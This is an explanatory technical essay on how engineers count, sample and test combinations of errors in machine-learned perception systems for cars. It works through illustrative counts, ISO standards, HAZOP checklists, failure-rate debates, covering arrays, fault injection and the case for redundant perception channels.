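The new Part 5 still covers the hardware metrics and the evaluation of random hardware failures. It still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. Manufacturers won't have to apply the new edition to systems already in development when ISO publishes it, so cars designed under the 2018 targets will continue to enter production for some years.

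## Counting error combinations in a machine-learned perception system

The hardware metrics in ISO 26262 leave out mistakes by the software that interprets a car's sensor data. Much of this perception software is machine-learned, meaning engineers train it on examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Its errors can combine as stuck valves can, but the number of combinations also depends on the weather, the light and the road.

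### An illustrative count

Suppose a perception system has five components. This system is invented, and its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Three detectors find objects in data from a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A tracker follows each object over time, and a predictor estimates where it will go.

Each component has six error types: a missed object, an invented object, a wrong class (such as a cyclist reported as a pedestrian), a wrong position, a wrong speed and a late output. Five components therefore have 30 failure modes, which form 435 pairs. In 75 of these pairs both errors are in the same component, and in the other 360 they are in different ones. At five minutes per pair, an analyst could examine all 435 in a week.

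But the effect of a pair depends on where the car is. A late camera output combined with a wrong radar speed may be harmless in a car park and fatal on a motorway in fog. The analyst therefore also needs a list of operating conditions:

| Operating condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, low sun, lit road at night, unlit road at night |
| Weather | Dry, rain, snow, fog |
| Road type | Motorway, country road, city street, car park |
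| Road layout | Straight, bend, hill crest, junction |
| Traffic | None, light, dense, stationary |
| Car's speed | Under 30, 30–60, 60–100, over 100 km/h |

Six conditions with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 settings. A few make no sense, but excluding car parks at more than 60 km/h, for example, would remove only an eighth of them. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the analysis would take this long:

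| What the analyst examines | Cells | Time at five minutes per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair, ignoring conditions | 435 | 36 hours |
| Each pair, changing one condition at a time | 10,440 | 5 months |
| Each pair in every setting | 1,781,760 | 74 years |
| Each triple in every setting | 16,629,760 | 693 years |

Going from pairs to triples of errors multiplies the number of cells by about nine, while adding the conditions multiplies it by 4,096. Changing one condition at a time keeps the work manageable but misses combinations such as low sun and rain. Combinatorial tests, which sample combinations of settings, are a compromise between changing one condition at a time and covering every combination.

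### Why the real number is larger

Perception errors vary in size and duration, whereas a valve that is stuck open is always in the same state. A position error of 20 centimetres rarely matters, but one of three metres can make a parked car appear to be in the wrong lane. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will usually find them in the next, but if it misses them for two seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. With only two sizes and two durations for each error type, the system would have 120 failure modes and 7,140 pairs, which would take about 1,200 years to examine in every setting.

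Each error also affects a particular object. Missing a child is worse than missing a parked van, and a detector can miss both at once. The 435 pairs leave out that case because they don't pair an error type with itself. If the car has ten objects around it and any of the 30 errors can affect each one, there are 300 possible errors and 44,850 pairs, or about 184 million cells.

Analysts of valves and circuits can exclude combinations of contradictory failures. A perception component, however, can make more than one error at a time. For example, a camera detector can miss a child on the left of an image and falsely detect a car on the right. Two errors contradict each other only if they concern the same object at the same moment. It would therefore be wrong to exclude all 75 pairs within components, although doing so would reduce the 74 years to 61.

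*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots if it finds one. The paper treats a false detection and a missed detection as mutually exclusive. This is justified because the system gives a single yes-or-no answer and the paper assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for the sign. Without that assumption, the detector could both miss the real sign and mistake something else for it.

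In some pairs, one error causes the other. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) points out that faults early in a perception system spread to later stages. In the illustrative system, the tracker works from the detectors' output and the predictor from the tracker's. In 252 of the 360 error pairs that span two components, one component therefore supplies data to the other, directly or through the tracker. If the camera misses a cyclist and the tracker then loses the cyclist, the second error may be a consequence of the first, like the blown fuse that followed the short circuit in the lighting circuit. Before dropping such a pair, an engineer would need to find out whether the tracker normally corrects the camera's mistake or repeats it.

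### What the published checklists contain

The six conditions in the table are a small selection. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) compiled a longer checklist of situations that make images hard for a computer to interpret. They used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more" or "other than" to each parameter of a system and ask what each deviation would mean. They preferred HAZOP to FMEA because it suits systems that analysts know little about at the start, and because the guide words prompt ideas.

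Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger followed light from its sources, through the air and off objects, to the camera and the software. This gave seven "locations" with 52 parameters in total. Applying 17 guide words to each parameter gave 884 combinations. For example, "more" applied to the intensity of a light source means the light is stronger than expected, which can overexpose the objects it falls on. Some combinations had no meaning and others had several, and the experts ended up with 947 entries. The researchers report that the work took nine experts a year.

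The list has changed since then, so its length depends on the version. *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) reports about 1,500 entries, while *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports more than 1,000.

Most entries describe a single deviation. A few describe combinations, such as a transparent object that surrounds and distorts another one, and the checklist has a separate location for interactions between objects. But the 947 original entries form 447,931 pairs, which is too many to analyze at a rate of a few hundred per year.

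Six experts then checked which entries on the list applied to stereo vision, in which software estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. They kept 289, rejected 552 as irrelevant and could not judge the other 106 from the available test images. If these 289 hazards replaced the six conditions in the illustrative count, an analyst considering one hazard at a time would need about five years to fill in 125,715 cells. Considering two at a time would take about 750 years.

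The hazards affect performance. Zendel and colleagues marked the parts of test images that contained a hazard and ran six stereo vision programs on the images. Depending on the program and the set of images, the error rate in the marked areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image. They did not measure the combined effect of two hazards. Many combined effects of light sources, air and sensors were absent from all three sets of test images, so engineers who relied on those images would have been unlikely to discover them by accident.

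A later version of the method is even less suited to testing combinations. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) reduced about 750 generic entries to 117 specific ones for stereo vision, leaving out duplicates, most hazards that involve time, and those they considered too extreme. When several images showed the same hazard, they preferred one with no other hazard in it. That makes it easier to tell why a program failed, just as an FMEA worksheet is easier to read with one failure per line, but a program could pass every such test and still fail when two hazards coincide. They found 48 of the 117 hazards in the datasets they examined, while 50 appeared in none of them. One missing case was a pair of cameras that are both dirty, but in different places.

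*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns that the number of cases explodes when engineers try to cover the whole checklist systematically in their test data.

### What the standards add

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when low sun blinds a camera. It uses the term "triggering conditions" for the circumstances that set off the dangerous behaviour. Low sun and a wet road that reflects it could together form one triggering condition, but engineers still have to think of such combinations.

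ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) says engineers use it alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, the type of model most modern perception software uses. ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on them and recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness tests, but existing standards still don't fully cover the networks' weaknesses.

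*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements. They include safety analyses, weaknesses found in operation, and a definition of the input space, the range of inputs that the component must handle. This definition strongly affects the number of combinations because it determines which conditions the analyst must consider.

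### Limiting the permitted conditions

A manufacturer can forbid the system to operate in difficult conditions. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. If the illustrative car may drive itself only by day or in low sun, and only in dry or rainy weather, the number of settings falls from 4,096 to 1,024 and the 74 years fall to about 19.

How much risk operating limits remove depends on how engineers write them. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a program that looks for defects in images of welds. Experts specified an acceptable brightness, a rotation of at most 30 degrees either way, and a shift of at most 5 millimetres. Each limit is sensible by itself, but together they permit a dim image of a part that is rotated by 30 degrees and shifted by 5 millimetres. If the engineers set each limit by varying one condition while the others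 were normal, they would have no evidence that the program works under that combination.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) offers a possible way round this for automated parking. Its method starts from a fault tree for a collision with a hidden pedestrian, derives the relevant conditions, and uses decision trees to adjust their limits as simulation data comes in. Because each branch of a decision tree can contain several conditions, the tree could allow dusk and rain separately but forbid them together, though learning this would require data from rainy evenings.

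Conditions can also change during a journey, so the car needs a way to detect that it has left the permitted range. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that uses a model's past behaviour to learn where the model performs reliably. But if fog comes down and the monitor fails to recognise it, the car will keep driving in conditions that the analysts left out. Restricting the conditions therefore removes thousands of cells but adds a new pair, "outside the permitted conditions" with "monitor fails", which should have its own line in the analysis.

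### Grouping errors by their effect

Analysts can also merge errors that have similar consequences. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, wrote an FMEA worksheet for software that reads traffic signs. It has eight failure modes, including no output, late output and a blocked camera, but they concentrate on one, which is mistaking one sign for another. The German collection of sign images that they used has 43 kinds of sign, so there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible mistakes. They sort these into three levels of severity:

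| Level | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No safety risk | 0 |
| 1 | Minor; an accident is unlikely | 1 |
| 2 | May lead to a serious accident | 10 |

The software's risk score is the sum of each mistake's score multiplied by the share of test images in which that mistake occurred. The 1,806 mistakes form about 1.6 million pairs, but grouping them into three levels leaves only six kinds of pair.

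Level 0 mixes errors that hardly matter with errors that are dangerous when combined with another failure. Reading a pedestrian crossing sign as a school crossing sign hardly matters, because both tell the driver to watch for people. Reading a stop sign as "go right" is also level 0, but it is safe only if something else stops the car when there is traffic on the crossing road. If the radar misses an approaching lorry at the same moment, the two errors together can be fatal, yet the misread sign's score of zero removes it from the calculation. The flat spare tyre was likewise rated mild because it matters only when another failure occurs. The NERVA categories from the rocket programme would put the misread stop sign in IIB, one failure away from catastrophe, and so separate it from the confused crossing signs.

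### Asking experts to rank the errors

When no failure data exist, analysts often ask experts to score each error. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, do this for a hospital in which a program marks possible tumours on a scan and physicians then review the results. Many things can go wrong in such a program, but they reduce the causes of a wrong prediction to three:

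| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Lack of detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Model too sensitive to small changes in its input | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The scores are only examples, and Mercolli and colleagues question whether multiplying them is meaningful. Their fault tree is more useful for combinations. It joins a wrong output and a missed review with an AND gate, because the patient gets the wrong prescription only if the program makes a mistake and the physicians fail to notice. On that basis, they would lower the score for lack of detectability in a second round, which would bring the product below 240.

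This is reasonable if the physicians would catch most mistakes, but the two failures may not be independent. A poor scan could mislead both the program and the people checking it. The physicians may also become less careful if the program is nearly always right. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents a version of FMEA for artificial intelligence that lists this tendency, called automation bias, among the human conditions that affect whether technical failures do harm. It also holds that each cause contributes to failures at more than one level of the system. A ranking of single causes doesn't show which of them could produce both failures in a pair.

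### Do learned components have failure rates?

AutoSteve, the program that analysed the lighting circuit, dropped a pair of failures if its likelihood was 1 in 10⁹ or less. To use such a cut-off for perception errors, an engineer would need a failure rate for each error. It is disputed whether those rates exist, and whether machine-learned components differ from ordinary software in a way that matters here.

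Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) conclude in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard's existing recommendations on failure analysis are adequate for learned components. They accept that these components have faults of their own, such as bad training data or an unsuitable network design. But such a fault can only make the component give a wrong output more often, and most failures of ordinary software are also wrong outputs for some input.

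The established methods therefore still work for pairs. An engineer can enter "camera misses object" into HiP-HOPS as easily as "sensor reads too high". It would be a mistake, though, to give each component only one failure mode, "wrong output". The illustrative system would then have just ten pairs, but a missed pedestrian and a falsely detected one would count as the same failure, even though the first leads to a collision and the second to needless braking.

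The argument doesn't justify a likelihood cut-off, though. ISO 26262 gives no failure rates for ordinary software either, and Pai notes that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid them. If a learned component fails like software, an engineer can list its failures in the usual way but still has no failure rates to multiply to estimate how likely a combination is.

The case against a fixed failure rate starts from how a trained model works. Once training is over, a model that no longer learns will give the same answer every time it receives the same image. Its errors are therefore properties of the images. A relay may fail on any day, but a detector that misses a pedestrian in one particular image will always miss the pedestrian in that image. Pai defines the probability of failure accordingly:

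P(failure) = Σ w(x) P(x)

Here w(x) is 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, P(x) is the probability of meeting that input, and the sum runs over all possible inputs. The component determines w(x), but the surroundings determine P(x), which engineers may not know. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in most conditions and 10% on rainy nights, the same software has an overall miss rate of 1.45% in a car that does 5% of its driving on rainy nights and 4.6% in one that does 40%.

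Salay and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that a measured error rate may not match the rate on the road, and that because dangerous situations are rare, the training examples may contain too few of them.

A perception component's error rate can vary widely with the images it is given. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, their best sign reader was right 98.16% of the time on ordinary test images and 55.47% of the time on images altered slightly to mislead it. We shouldn't expect ordinary weather to have this effect, since the changes were designed to cause errors. But the software was the same in both tests, so the component has no single failure rate that applies to all conditions.

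Pai still thinks a rate can be useful if engineers state which inputs it refers to. In his aircraft example, the system must not fail to confirm a sign more than 2 times in 10,000. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. With a 10% chance of a miss per image, the system fails about 0.5 times in 10,000, which meets the target. He assumes the misses are independent, which would not hold if glare covered the sign in all 12 images.

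If fog doubled the miss rate to 20%, the probability of failure would be about 39 in 10,000, or 78 times as high. An engineer who used the 10% figure for a car or aircraft in fog could easily drop a pair that belongs in the analysis.

Measuring the rate separately in each condition would solve this problem but require a lot of data. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Doing the same for each of the 4,096 settings in the illustrative count would take about 108 million images. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) proposes estimating failure probabilities for perception components, but stresses that reliable components need large amounts of data and that engineers must quantify the remaining uncertainty.

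The definition extends to pairs of components. If v(x) is 1 when a second component gets input x wrong, the likelihood that both are wrong is Σ w(x) v(x) P(x). This depends on how many inputs both components get wrong, which can't be determined from their separate error rates. The overlap matters most for redundant sensors.

Salay and colleagues are right about how to list failures, but their argument leaves the cut-off without a basis. An engineer who still wants a cut-off should apply it separately in each setting and keep any pair of failures whose probability exceeds it in at least one. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 object in 100,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog, and the car spends a thousandth of its time in fog. Each detector then misses about 2 objects in 100,000 on average. Multiplying the two averages gives about 4 in 10 billion, so AutoSteve's default limit would remove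 the pair. In fog, the same multiplication gives 1 in 10,000.

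## Testing a sample of combinations instead of all of them

An engineer without reliable failure rates can't use a likelihood cut-off to decide which combinations to drop, but can use combinatorial testing instead. The engineer picks a small set of tests in which every pair of values, or every triple, occurs at least once, and doesn't try to cover every larger combination, on the assumption that few failures depend on them.

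### How a few tests cover every pair

Suppose a car must cope with two kinds of light, two kinds of weather and two road layouts. That makes eight settings, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Light | Weather | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Straight |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Bend |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Bend |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Straight |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of their values. Engineers call such a table a covering array. A set of tests has t-way coverage if every combination of values of any t factors occurs in at least one test, so these four tests have two-way coverage. They don't have three-way coverage, because they include only four of the eight combinations of all three factors, and a car that leaves the road only on wet bends at night would pass all of them.

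The saving grows with the number of factors, since one test with many factors contains many pairs and triples. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of ten on-off settings, which have 1,024 combinations, though 13 tests cover every triple. With 34 such settings, the number of combinations rises to about 17 billion, and 33 tests cover every triple.

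For n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every t-way combination of values is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, while raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by about v. Random selection is less efficient. For ten factors with four values each, 151 well-chosen tests cover every three-way combination, but random selection would take more than 900.

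### How many factors it takes to trigger a software failure

The argument for testing only small combinations is based on records of real failures. For example, one recalled ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. That failure depends on two factors, so a test set with two-way coverage would include the combination that triggers it.

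Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), counted the factors behind 329 error reports from a NASA database system under development. They compared the result with earlier counts for medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn and colleagues later combined these figures with two more sets of data. The table gives the percentage of failures that need no more than the stated number of factors:

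| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

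Researchers planted the errors in the collision avoidance software, while the errors in the other systems arose naturally. No failure needed more than six factors. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that testing every pair of factors can miss 10% to 40% or more of bugs, and that testing all combinations of four to six factors may give reasonably high assurance.

The records are less complete than they appear in the table. The row for medical devices uses only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other reports didn't contain enough information to count the conditions. Failures with many conditions are probably the hardest to describe, so the missing reports may include more of them. A failure that needs seven unusual conditions may also be missing because it hasn't happened yet or nobody has worked out its cause. But where browser and server reports were ambiguous, the researchers made cautious assumptions,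 so some of the failures that seem to need five or six factors may need fewer.

Later work mostly supports the pattern, though much of it comes from the same group. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the limit of six has held for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, cites several studies in which tests of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive tests found, but adds that this is not guaranteed.

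It is unclear whether the pattern changes as software matures. In a 2012 talk published by NASA, Kuhn asked whether the faults that remain after users have found the simpler ones need more factors to trigger them. His 2004 paper had found no clear difference between products in use and projects under development. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) report that bugs that are hard to locate tend to involve more factors. Tests can find these bugs with high assurance only if indirect factors, such as the state of other software on the machine, are present during the test.

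These counts are hard to apply to component failures for a more basic reason. They mostly count the inputs and settings that expose one mistake in a program, whereas the number of failed components a system can survive depends on its design. If a system fails only when all three of its redundant channels fail, testing every pair would miss every dangerous combination.

### Sampling the 360 error pairs

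The invented perception system from the previous section has 360 pairs of errors in different components. It also has six operating conditions with four values each, which gives 4,096 settings. Suppose each test is a simulated drive with exactly two errors, so that no third error can hide their effect.

Testing each error pair once takes 360 tests. Each test sets all six conditions, so four tests per error pair, or 1,440 in total, can cover every value of each condition. The first test uses the first value of each condition, the second uses the second, and so on. Any two conditions have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, and each test covers only one, so covering every pair of condition values takes at least 16 tests per error pair, or 5,760 in total.

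At one minute per simulation, the computing time would be:

| What the tests show for each error pair | Tests per error pair | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting | 1 | 360 | 6 hours |
| Every condition value | 4 | 1,440 | 1 day |
| Every pair of condition values | at least 16 | at least 5,760 | 4 days |
| Every triple of condition values | at least 64 | at least 23,040 | 16 days |
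| Every combination of four condition values | at least 256 | at least 92,160 | 64 days |
| Every setting | 4,096 | 1,474,560 | 1,024 days |

The real minimum for pairs is slightly higher than 16. With exactly 16 tests, each pair of values would occur only once, so no two tests could match on more than one condition. But each test would have to match three others on each of the six conditions. That requires 18 different tests besides the first, and there are only 15.

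Two errors and two conditions make four factors, and four or fewer factors were enough to cause 89% to 100% of the failures in the NIST table. The sample is much weaker if the danger needs three conditions, such as low sun, rain and a hill crest. Three conditions have 64 combinations of values, and 16 tests can cover at most 16 of them, so the engineer would miss at least three quarters of such cases.

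### Packing more errors into each test

A test could instead contain one error in each of the five components. Each test would then include ten error pairs instead of one, and the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of condition values would fall from 5,760 to 576.

The extra errors can hide each other's effects, which engineers call masking. Suppose the camera and the radar both miss a pedestrian while the lidar reports an obstacle that isn't there. The car brakes for the false obstacle and stops before it reaches the pedestrian. The test passes, and the engineer records "camera misses" with "radar misses" as a harmless pair. One error can also cancel another in a test with only two, but then the result correctly describes that pair.

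Failed tests are also harder to interpret. If a test with five errors ends in a collision, the cause could be any of 5 single errors, 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 sets of four, or all five together. Kuhn and colleagues shorten this list by removing every combination that also occurred in a passed test. They warn that many candidates usually remain and that finding the exact cause may take much more testing. Their method also assumes that a harmful combination causes a failure every time. Masking violates this assumption. Because the car passed the test in which it braked for a false obstacle, the method would wrongly rule out the pair of errors that prevented it from detecting the pedestrian.

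If an engineer tests all error pairs in the same 16 or so settings, they can check whether a failure needs both errors by running each of the 30 errors alone in those settings, along with one drive in each setting with no error. This adds 31 × 16 = 496 tests, about 9% more. But every pair then misses the same settings. Using different settings for different pairs would cover more of the 4,096 settings but require more single-error tests for comparison.

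### What covering arrays find in learned models

Engineers who test a learned model must first decide what to combine. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes three methods that combine different things. DeepCT combines the activity of neurons inside the network, LV-CIT combines the labels that an image can have, and CIT4DNN combines regions of a compressed representation of the images. Full coverage under one method does not guarantee coverage under another. For example, a set of images could contain every pair of labels, such as "bicycle" with "bus", but no images that show rain.

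To measure how much a sample misses, researchers need to run the complete set as well. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* with models that answer questions about photographs. They took 1,500 questions, each with its photograph, and altered the photographs in five ways (such as blur) and the wording of the questions in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of one image change with one text change. Running everything on four models produced about 2.6 million answers.

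One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and under all 40 single changes. It failed only 0.5% of the combined tests on these questions, but 28.7% of the questions had at least one combination that it failed. In one case, the model still gave the correct answer, "black", when the test included either slight blur or a few misread letters, but it answered "brown" when the test included both.

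Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations for each question. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that each method found:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| By the failures of three other models | 80% | 80% |

The four factors in the covering arrays were the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change. The arrays included every pair of values, but many failures depended on a particular combination of all four. Following NIST's advice to cover four to six factors would not save any work here, because four-way coverage means running all 400 combinations. The results show that two-way coverage can miss nearly half of the vulnerable cases, but the percentages may not hold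 for a car's perception system, because the tested models were general-purpose and had at most 8 billion parameters.

Another approach is to predict the results of larger combinations from those of smaller ones. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested five models, including an object detector for driving images and a traffic sign reader. Three kinds of image change at six levels each, counting "no change" as a level, give 216 tests. They ran the 91 tests with at most two changes and trained a separate model on the results to predict the other 125.

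If the changes acted independently, multiplying the accuracies under the single changes would be enough to predict accuracy under a combination, but the trained model can also account for changes that make each other worse. Its average predictions for groups of tests were mostly close to the measured accuracy. In the group with only strong triple changes, none of which were in its training data, the largest error was 11 percentage points.

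This is useful for estimating average accuracy, but the average doesn't show which images fail. Wan and Wang's 0.5% failure rate would look excellent in such a prediction, even though more than a quarter of the questions were vulnerable.

Research on driving scenarios has not settled how much coverage is enough. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes covering every pair or triple of the most influential factors. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines single-feature and pair coverage into one weighted score. With equal weights, a test set that covers 100% of single features but only 20% of pairs scores 60%, the same as one that covers 60% of each, so an engineer should look at the two figures separately.

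According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing methods of selecting parameters, including combinatorial testing, lack a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review involving industry practitioners, also lists coverage targets among the remaining challenges. Random routes are a poor substitute because they seldom include rare features. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives roundabouts as an example.

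### What one passed test proves

In a covering array, a combination counts as covered after a single test. That is reasonable for a program that always behaves the same way under the same settings. But a combination such as "rain at night" includes pedestrians in different clothes at different distances, so a perception system can pass one test in those conditions and fail the next.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers* recommends reporting success rates with a Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true rate probably lies. If all n tests pass, the lower end of the 95% interval is

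n / (n + 3.84)

After one pass, the lower end of the confidence interval for the pass rate is 21%, so the system might still fail in up to 79% of such cases. Raising the lower end to 99% takes 381 passes in a row. Running that many tests for each of the 5,760 combinations in the sample would take about 2.2 million tests, more than running every error pair once in every setting.

The tests are more informative as a group. If all 5,760 passed, the lower end of the confidence interval for the whole sample's pass rate would be 99.93%. But that rate is an average, so one error pair could still fail often on rainy nights.

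Even an identical test can give a different result when repeated. Wan and Wang reran every failed combined test on the two Qwen models, with settings meant to make the answers repeatable. About 10% of the failures did not recur, and 0.3% to 0.6% of a matched group of passed tests failed the second time.

Continuous conditions such as speed add to the uncertainty, because an engineer building a covering array has to divide them into ranges and pick a value from each. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo point out that this assumes the system performs equally well throughout a range. A car that passes at 80 km/h may fail at 95, though both speeds are in the 60–100 range. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers* therefore adds tests at both ends of each range.

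Those tests work well if the danger increases steadily, as it does when a road becomes more slippery. A learned model may respond less regularly to stronger changes. In Wan and Wang's tests of two Qwen models, 11% to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 combinations of the strongest changes still failed in another combination. This may be partly because each strength was a separate random version of the change, so a weaker version could alter a different word.

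One remedy is to draw several random values from each range. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes methods that first choose combinations of ranges and then draw specific values from them, often according to how common the values are on real roads. This gives a better estimate of everyday performance but makes rare, dangerous values less likely to appear.

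An array of error pairs also doesn't specify which error starts first or how long each lasts. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo caution that combinatorial testing may be less effective for real-time software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. The engineer could add start time and duration as factors, but would have to divide them into ranges too.

### Choosing the combinations most likely to do harm

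Engineers can use what they know about a system to concentrate tests on the dangerous combinations instead of spreading them evenly. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha et al., 2019) introduces DriveFI, a tool that does this for a simulated self-driving car. Its fault injector changes values in the car's software and hardware to imitate faults. The number of possible tests is very large because any fault can occur in any traffic scene.

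DriveFI chooses among them with a Bayesian network, a model of how likely each quantity in a system is to take a certain value given the others. It uses the network to estimate what would happen if a given fault occurred in a given scene, which is much faster than simulating it. It then selects the faults and scenes most likely to break a safety condition. Jha and colleagues report that this made their search 3,690 times faster. The same speedup would cut the 1,024 days for the invented perception system to less than seven hours, but there is no reason to expect that speedup for another system.

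DriveFI uses the network's predictions to decide which faults to prune. If the network doesn't represent a way a fault can spread, it will rate that fault as harmless and DriveFI will not select it. DriveFI can also inject faults at random, so engineers can run a random sample of the rejected cases and count how many are dangerous.

Wan and Wang's best method also used earlier knowledge, ranking the 400 combinations by how often three other models had failed on them in tests with different photographs. After only ten tests per question, it found about 70% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models, compared with about 30% for the method that starts with the strongest changes. Collecting the failure records from scratch would take 327,000 to 420,000 model runs, so the method is mainly useful when engineers have already tested earlier models. A combination that caused none of those models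 to fail would come late in the ranking, even if the new model was vulnerable to it.

An engineer can also use single failures to decide which larger combinations to test. In *One Bit is (Not) Enough* (2017), Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson studied bit flips, in which radiation changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse inside a processor. They asked whether several flips are more likely than one to make a program finish normally but with a wrong result that nothing reports. They could not test every combination. One of their smaller programs, which sorts words, had 2.6 million instructions where they could inject a flip, which makes about 3.4 trillion pairs.

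They grouped the combinations by the maximum number of flips, from 2 to 30, and by the distance between flips, from 0 to 1,000 instructions. Adding single flips and using two injection methods gave 182 groups for each of 15 programs. They ran 10,000 randomly chosen cases from each group, 27.3 million in total.

In 92% of the groups, single flips caused at least as many unreported wrong results as multiple flips. Extra flips often crashed the program, which made the problem visible. In the other 8%, multiple flips caused a higher rate of unreported wrong results, by up to 17 percentage points for a program that does basic mathematics. Two or three flips were nearly always enough to reach the highest rate, so there was little reason to test more.

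Sangchoolie and colleagues then found that if a single flip had led to a crash or another visible problem, adding more flips at the same starting point rarely produced an unreported wrong result instead. If the single flip had been harmless, the outcome varied widely between programs. Further flips turned up to 82% of these cases into unreported wrong results in a program that calculates checksums, but none in a program that computes secure hashes. They therefore recommend starting multiple flips only where a single flip is harmless.

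This reverses the FMEA practice of setting aside failures that have no effect by themselves. The flat spare tyre and the fuel system's fifth valve would be the first candidates to combine with other failures.

The rule of dropping combinations that start with a visible failure depends on which outcomes count as safe. Sangchoolie and colleagues treat a crash as better than an unreported error, because another part of the system can notice the crash and respond. In one image-processing program, 13% to 15% of the visible failures still became unreported errors after further bit flips, so the rule would drop some harmful cases even by their own measure. In a car that must keep driving, such as one with BMW's automated system, a crash of the main channel makes the car depend on its backup. An engineer who followed the rule would never test whether a second failure then disables that backup.

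## Multiplying the error rates of redundant perception channels

A self-driving car can tolerate an error in one perception channel if another channel is right at that moment, so some manufacturers build two or more channels, each with its own sensors and its own model of the road. If the channels are rarely wrong and their errors are independent, multiplying their error rates gives a very small probability that both are wrong at once. An analyst could easily decide that the failure pair "both channels miss the pedestrian" isn't worth examining.

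### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, starts from the amount of test driving that would otherwise be needed to show that a car is safe. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at one per million hours and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Even a billion hours without a fatal accident would be weak evidence of that, because a car that causes one per billion hours on average has a 37% chance of causing none in that time. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test after every change to the software.

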